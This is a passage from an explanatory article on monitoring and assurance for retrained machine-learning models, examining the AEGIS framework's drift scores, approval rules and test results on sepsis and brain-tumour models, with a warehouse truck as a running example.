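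UL 4600 has come closest to everyday use. Developers of driverless vehicles cite it when describing their safety cases, but they rarely publish their indicators with thresholds and results, so outsiders can't tell how often an indicator has overturned a claim. Carlan and colleagues demonstrated their proposal on a template, and DNV doesn't name any system on which anyone has used AssuranceOps.

Some of the tools already exist. *AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) describes a certification scheme that runs in Jira, a common task-tracking program, alongside a pipeline that tests models automatically. The scheme lists 260 ways of showing compliance, which include technical tests, documents and working procedures. Software can rerun many of the tests overnight, but people have to check whether a procedure still works. The scheme is closer to a checklist than to an assurance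 case, because it tracks whether a developer has met each objective but doesn't include an overall argument about a particular system in a particular setting.

### AEGIS: four decisions and an alarm

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) turned monitoring rules into software and tried it on hospital data. The software oversees the retraining of medical models under a change control plan. In the main example, the model predicts which intensive-care patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data cover 20,336 patients from one hospital, Hospital A. The researchers set aside 4,067 of them as a fixed test group and never trained the model on their data.

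After each retraining, AEGIS takes the first of these decisions whose condition applies:

1. **Reject** the new model if its sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it finds, is below 0.65.
2. Send it to **clinical review** if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version (0.723).
3. Give **conditional approval**, with extra monitoring, if the new data have drifted moderately or there is a concern about fairness or explainability.
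4. Otherwise, **approve** it.

AEGIS also tests the model already in use on the newest batch of patients. It raises a separate alarm if the model's sensitivity on that batch is below 0.65, if that sensitivity is lower than on the fixed test group by more than a set tolerance, or if the new data have drifted severely.

The two outputs concern different questions, so any combination is possible. The worst is a rejection with an alarm, because the model in use may be failing and no replacement is ready. The hospital may then have to do without a prediction. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* also relies on this option, because none of the approval policies it considers is necessarily safe under shifting data unless the system can abstain.

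### How the drift score works

AEGIS compares 34 features of the new patients, such as temperature or heart rate, with those of earlier patients. For each feature it uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*_old(*x*) be the share of earlier patients with a value of at most *x*, and *F*_new(*x*) the same share in the new batch. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|.

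If 40% of earlier patients and 65% of new ones have a temperature of at most 37 °C, *D* is at least 0.25. The test then checks whether chance alone could easily produce a gap this large.

With 34 tests at the usual 5% level, an average of 1.7 would give a false positive even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the level by the number of tests, so each feature has to pass a level of 0.05/34, or about 0.0015. The drift score is the share of features that still differ significantly:

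*S* = (number of features with a significant difference) / 34.

Moderate drift means a score from 0.30 to 0.70, or at least 11 changed features. Severe drift means a score above 0.90, or at least 31 changed features. Afdideh and colleagues left the range between 0.70 and 0.90 as a buffer to keep the output from flipping between a conditional approval and an alarm. But under the published rules, a score of 0.80 triggers neither a conditional approval nor an alarm. If the other checks pass, a batch with 27 changed features leads to full approval, while one with 14 leads only to conditional approval.

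### Detecting a real difference between hospitals

To test the drift score, the researchers drew 100 batches of patients of each size from Hospital A and 100 from a second hospital, B. They compared each batch with a reference group from A. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random batch from B gets a higher drift score than a random batch from A, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

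| Patients per batch | AUC | Average drift score for Hospital B | Hospital B batches that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.538 | 100% |

In batches of 100 patients, the score separated the hospitals perfectly, but no batch reached the threshold for moderate drift. Batches from A scored close to zero, so even a low score distinguished a batch from B. With 500 or more patients, every batch from B reached the threshold. No batch from A did at any size, but 100 batches without a false alarm rule out only false-alarm rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence, and the evidence is weaker if the resampled batches overlap.

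The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, but the average score rose from 0.039 to 0.538 because a larger sample makes smaller gaps significant. If the reference group is much larger than a batch of *n* patients, the smallest significant gap at this level is roughly 1.9/√*n*, which is 0.38 for 25 patients and 0.085 for 500. The score therefore reflects batch size as well as the amount of drift, so a fixed threshold of 0.30 is strict for a large hospital and lenient for a small one. Thresholds that depend on batch size would solve this.

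This is the study's strongest evidence, because the difference between the hospitals was real and the researchers had not tuned the thresholds on Hospital B, though it comes from a single pair of hospitals. The truck's 700 encounters a week would exceed the 500 cases needed in the study, but a dozen workers who pass the truck every day provide much less information than 700 different patients. The operator would also have to replace heart rate and temperature with measurable features of the images, such as brightness or the colour of clothing.

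### Runs built to trigger each decision

The other main test on the sepsis data used a sequence of 11 model versions. Versions 0 to 5 learned from ordinary Hospital A data. For versions 6 to 10, the researchers designed the batches to trigger particular outputs.

| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary patients from Hospital A | 0.723–0.753 | 0 | Approve | No |
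| 6 | Half from Hospital A, half from B | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from Hospital A | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with all 34 features distorted | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | 3,000 patients from Hospital A | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false labels and heavy noise | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject | Yes |

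These runs can show that the system responds to a staged problem, but not how often it would detect a real one. Afdideh and colleagues make the same distinction. They also found that removing any one part of the decision logic changed at least one decision, but this is not very impressive because they had built a run for each part.

AEGIS's approval of version 8 is puzzling. Under the published rules, a model needs a sensitivity of at least 0.708 (the reference of 0.723 minus the tolerance of 0.015) to avoid clinical review. Version 7 went to review with a sensitivity of 0.702, but AEGIS approved version 8 even though its sensitivity was lower, at 0.697.

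The explanation is in the part of the article about removing components. Without the alarm, version 8 would have gone to clinical review. The complete system includes a "gold-standard deferral", which apparently suspends the comparison with the reference while the alarm is on. The main text doesn't define the deferral or explain when it ends.

Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk to the model in use strengthens the case for installing the new one. This makes sense only if the new model performs better on the changed data. The approval of version 8 was based on the fixed test group, which contains no distorted records, and on that group version 8 did worse than the last fully approved model, version 5 (0.697 against 0.753). If about 9% of the test group had sepsis, as in the first training set, version 8 found about 20 fewer of the roughly 360 sepsis patients than version 5 did. If a broken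 sensor caused the distortion, replacing the model wouldn't repair the sensor.

The approval also lowers a future standard, because part of the alarm compares the model in use with its own result on the fixed test group. Installing version 8 reduces that benchmark from 0.753 to 0.697. For the truck, an alarm should make it slow down or stop, and the tests for a new detector should stay as strict as before.

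Versions 7 and 8 differed by only about two patients. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test group, version 7 got the same decision only 59% of the time. The two versions may not have been worse models than version 0. After each retraining, the software chooses a new cut-off for predicting sepsis, and a higher cut-off finds fewer patients but also causes fewer false alarms. Version 7's specificity was 0.950, compared with 0.933 for version 0, and both ranked patients by risk equally well, with an AUC of 0.922. A different cut-off, rather than a worse model, may therefore have led to the review.

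Version 10 missed more than half of the sepsis patients, but its AUC for ranking patients was still 0.912. A monitor that tracked only AUC would hardly have detected the failure.

The 25,000 corrupted records stayed in the training data after version 10 was rejected, because the simulation adds new data whatever the decision about the model. By the end, they made up about half of the training data. AEGIS's design includes an expert review that should keep doubtful records out, and any real use would depend on that review.

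### A reference that moves with the model

AEGIS's second example is a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. Afdideh and colleagues measured how well its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed test group consisted of 200 patients scanned after treatment. From version 7 on, the researchers also trained the model on scans from before surgery. Version 7, trained with the first 200 of these scans, reached 0.742, but scores on the test group fell as the researchers added more. AEGIS rejected versions 8 to 12 because in this example it allowed no decline from the last approved version.

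The researchers also calculated what would have happened if AEGIS had tolerated a decline of 0.019:

| Version | Score | Compared with version 7 | Compared with the last approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.723 | Pass | Pass |
| 9 | 0.714 | Fail | Pass |
| 10 | 0.706 | Fail | Pass |
| 11 | 0.707 | Fail | Pass |
| 12 | 0.698 | Fail | Pass |

With the moving reference, all five versions pass, although the total loss of 0.044 is more than twice the tolerance. This is bio-creep with a real model and real scans. A slightly smaller tolerance of 0.018 would have stopped it at version 8.

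It is less clear that version 8 was really worse. Scores varied so much between patients that the average for 200 of them has a standard error of about 0.022, larger than the 0.019 difference. All versions were tested on the same patients, so a patient-by-patient comparison would be more precise. The test group also contains no pre-surgery scans, and the models scored up to 0.931 on new batches of those scans. A hospital that mainly needs outlines before surgery might prefer one of the rejected versions.

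### What the monitors miss

The drift score examines each feature separately, so it can't detect a change in how features occur together. In the truck's earlier reliability table, 7% of encounters take place in dim light and 4% involve someone partly hidden, including 1% with both. Suppose the share with both rises to 2% while the two totals stay the same:

| Situation | Share before | Share after | Probability of a miss |
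|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, fully visible | 90% | 91% | 0.0001 |
| Dim light, fully visible | 6% | 5% | 0.001 |
| Good light, partly hidden | 3% | 2% | 0.005 |
| Dim light, partly hidden | 1% | 2% | 0.05 |

The overall probability of a miss rises from 0.0008 to about 0.0012, above the operator's limit of 0.001. A monitor that checks lighting and visibility separately would report no change.

The score also cannot detect concept drift, such as the site manager's new rule about forklift drivers. AEGIS can detect it indirectly if the model in use performs badly on newly labelled data. A table in the March 2026 preprint by Afdideh and colleagues listed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a way to detect concept drift. The October version corrects this and leaves direct detection to future work.

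Checking a model's performance requires correct answers, which often arrive late. A hospital may not know whether a patient developed sepsis until the end of the stay. The AEGIS simulation avoided this delay because the researchers already had complete records, and even the model's inputs covered the whole stay. If the warehouse needs two weeks to label its footage, an alarm about version 47 arrives when the truck is running version 49. The answers can also be misleading. If doctors treat a patient early because of a correct warning and prevent sepsis, the record makes the warning look false.

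The drift score is the only part of AEGIS's alarm that works before patients' outcomes are known. No batch from Hospital B reached the score's alarm threshold of 0.90. A hospital with a similar change in its patients would have to wait for their outcomes before an alarm could go off.

Incident reports are even less likely to reveal a slow decline. Babic and colleagues (2025) studied MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports about medical devices. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the study covered 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. Drift is missing from the database because it doesn't count as an adverse event. A report describes something that happened to a patient, but a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70% shows up only when someone compares many patients.

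The same would happen in the warehouse. If the detector's misses doubled from 8 to 16 in 10,000, the truck would miss about 58 people a year instead of 29. If one miss in 100 caused an injury, expected injuries would rise from about 0.3 to 0.6 a year, and the accident book could easily be empty in both years.

### Who may change a claim

Software can update a case in ways that differ greatly in risk. Marking a claim as unsupported makes the operator more cautious, and a mistake usually costs only time. Restoring a claim or loosening a threshold lets the truck do more, and a mistake could injure someone. A sensible division for the truck might be:

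| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Add the result of a planned test | Software |
| Mark a claim as unsupported and slow the truck down | Software |
| Restore a claim after the detector has passed the planned tests | Software, with a notice to the safety engineer |
| Restore a claim after an unexplained failure | Safety engineer, after finding the cause |
| Change a threshold, or suspend a test | Safety engineer and an independent reviewer |
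| Change a claim, an assumption or the argument | The same two people, and the regulator if the change goes beyond what it approved |

Changes to thresholds need particular care because they can look like technical adjustments. Afdideh and colleagues lowered the start of moderate drift from 0.35 to 0.30 after examining the first six versions. They reported this openly and showed that it changed no decision. An operator under pressure could instead loosen a threshold after every alarm, and the assurance case would still show that the truck met all its limits. AEGIS's deferral should likewise need a reviewer's consent each time, because it suspends a test just when something has gone wrong.

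Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend giving each learned component an explicit contract. For the truck's detector, the contract could assume at least 50 lux of light and guarantee at most 8 misses in 10,000 encounters. If an assumption fails, the component should report that its output is unreliable instead of passing on a guess. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to keep numbered versions of these contracts and revise them along with the model, its data and the evidence from use. General-purpose AI models may help write the contracts, but a person or a separate tool has to check them. The same rule would suit an assurance case, because if a model could rewrite a claim to fit the latest data, the data would never show the claim to be false.

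### What a regulator can still approve

Under Britain's offshore regime, the description in an accepted safety case has the force of law. If software could rewrite that description every week, the operator would in effect be changing its own legal obligations. A regulator can avoid this by approving only the parts that stay fixed: the main claim and its limit, the argument, the indicators with their thresholds and actions, and the list of who may change what. The test results and version number can then change weekly. This is like approving a change control plan, but the approval also covers what happens when the current version starts to fail.

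The operator would also have to save a dated copy of the case for every version, with a fingerprint like the one in the truck's log. Otherwise, an investigator who opens the case after an accident would find the current claims instead of those that applied on the day of the accident. A regulator will not read 52 copies a year for every truck, but it could ask for a list of triggered rules, suspended tests and altered thresholds, and read the full case only where something on the list looks wrong. An empty list would need checking too, because it could mean either that the truck is safe or that the thresholds are too lenient.

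Afdideh and colleagues are cautious about the legal value of AEGIS. They match its decisions to American and European rules but call the matches "operational analogies". One match is doubtful, because it pairs a rejection with a new application to the FDA, when a manufacturer can choose not to install a failed version. They also note that medical devices in the EU must still meet the separate Medical Devices Regulation, and that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent to the FDA's plan. A European hospital supplier could use AEGIS to organise its records, but not to replace an assessment.

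A regulator that approves the rules should also test them. It could give the operator a month of old footage with planted faults, such as wrong labels, a darker aisle and a detector that overlooks kneeling people, then check which faults trigger an action and how quickly. The operator shouldn't know the faults in advance, or it could set the thresholds to catch exactly those.
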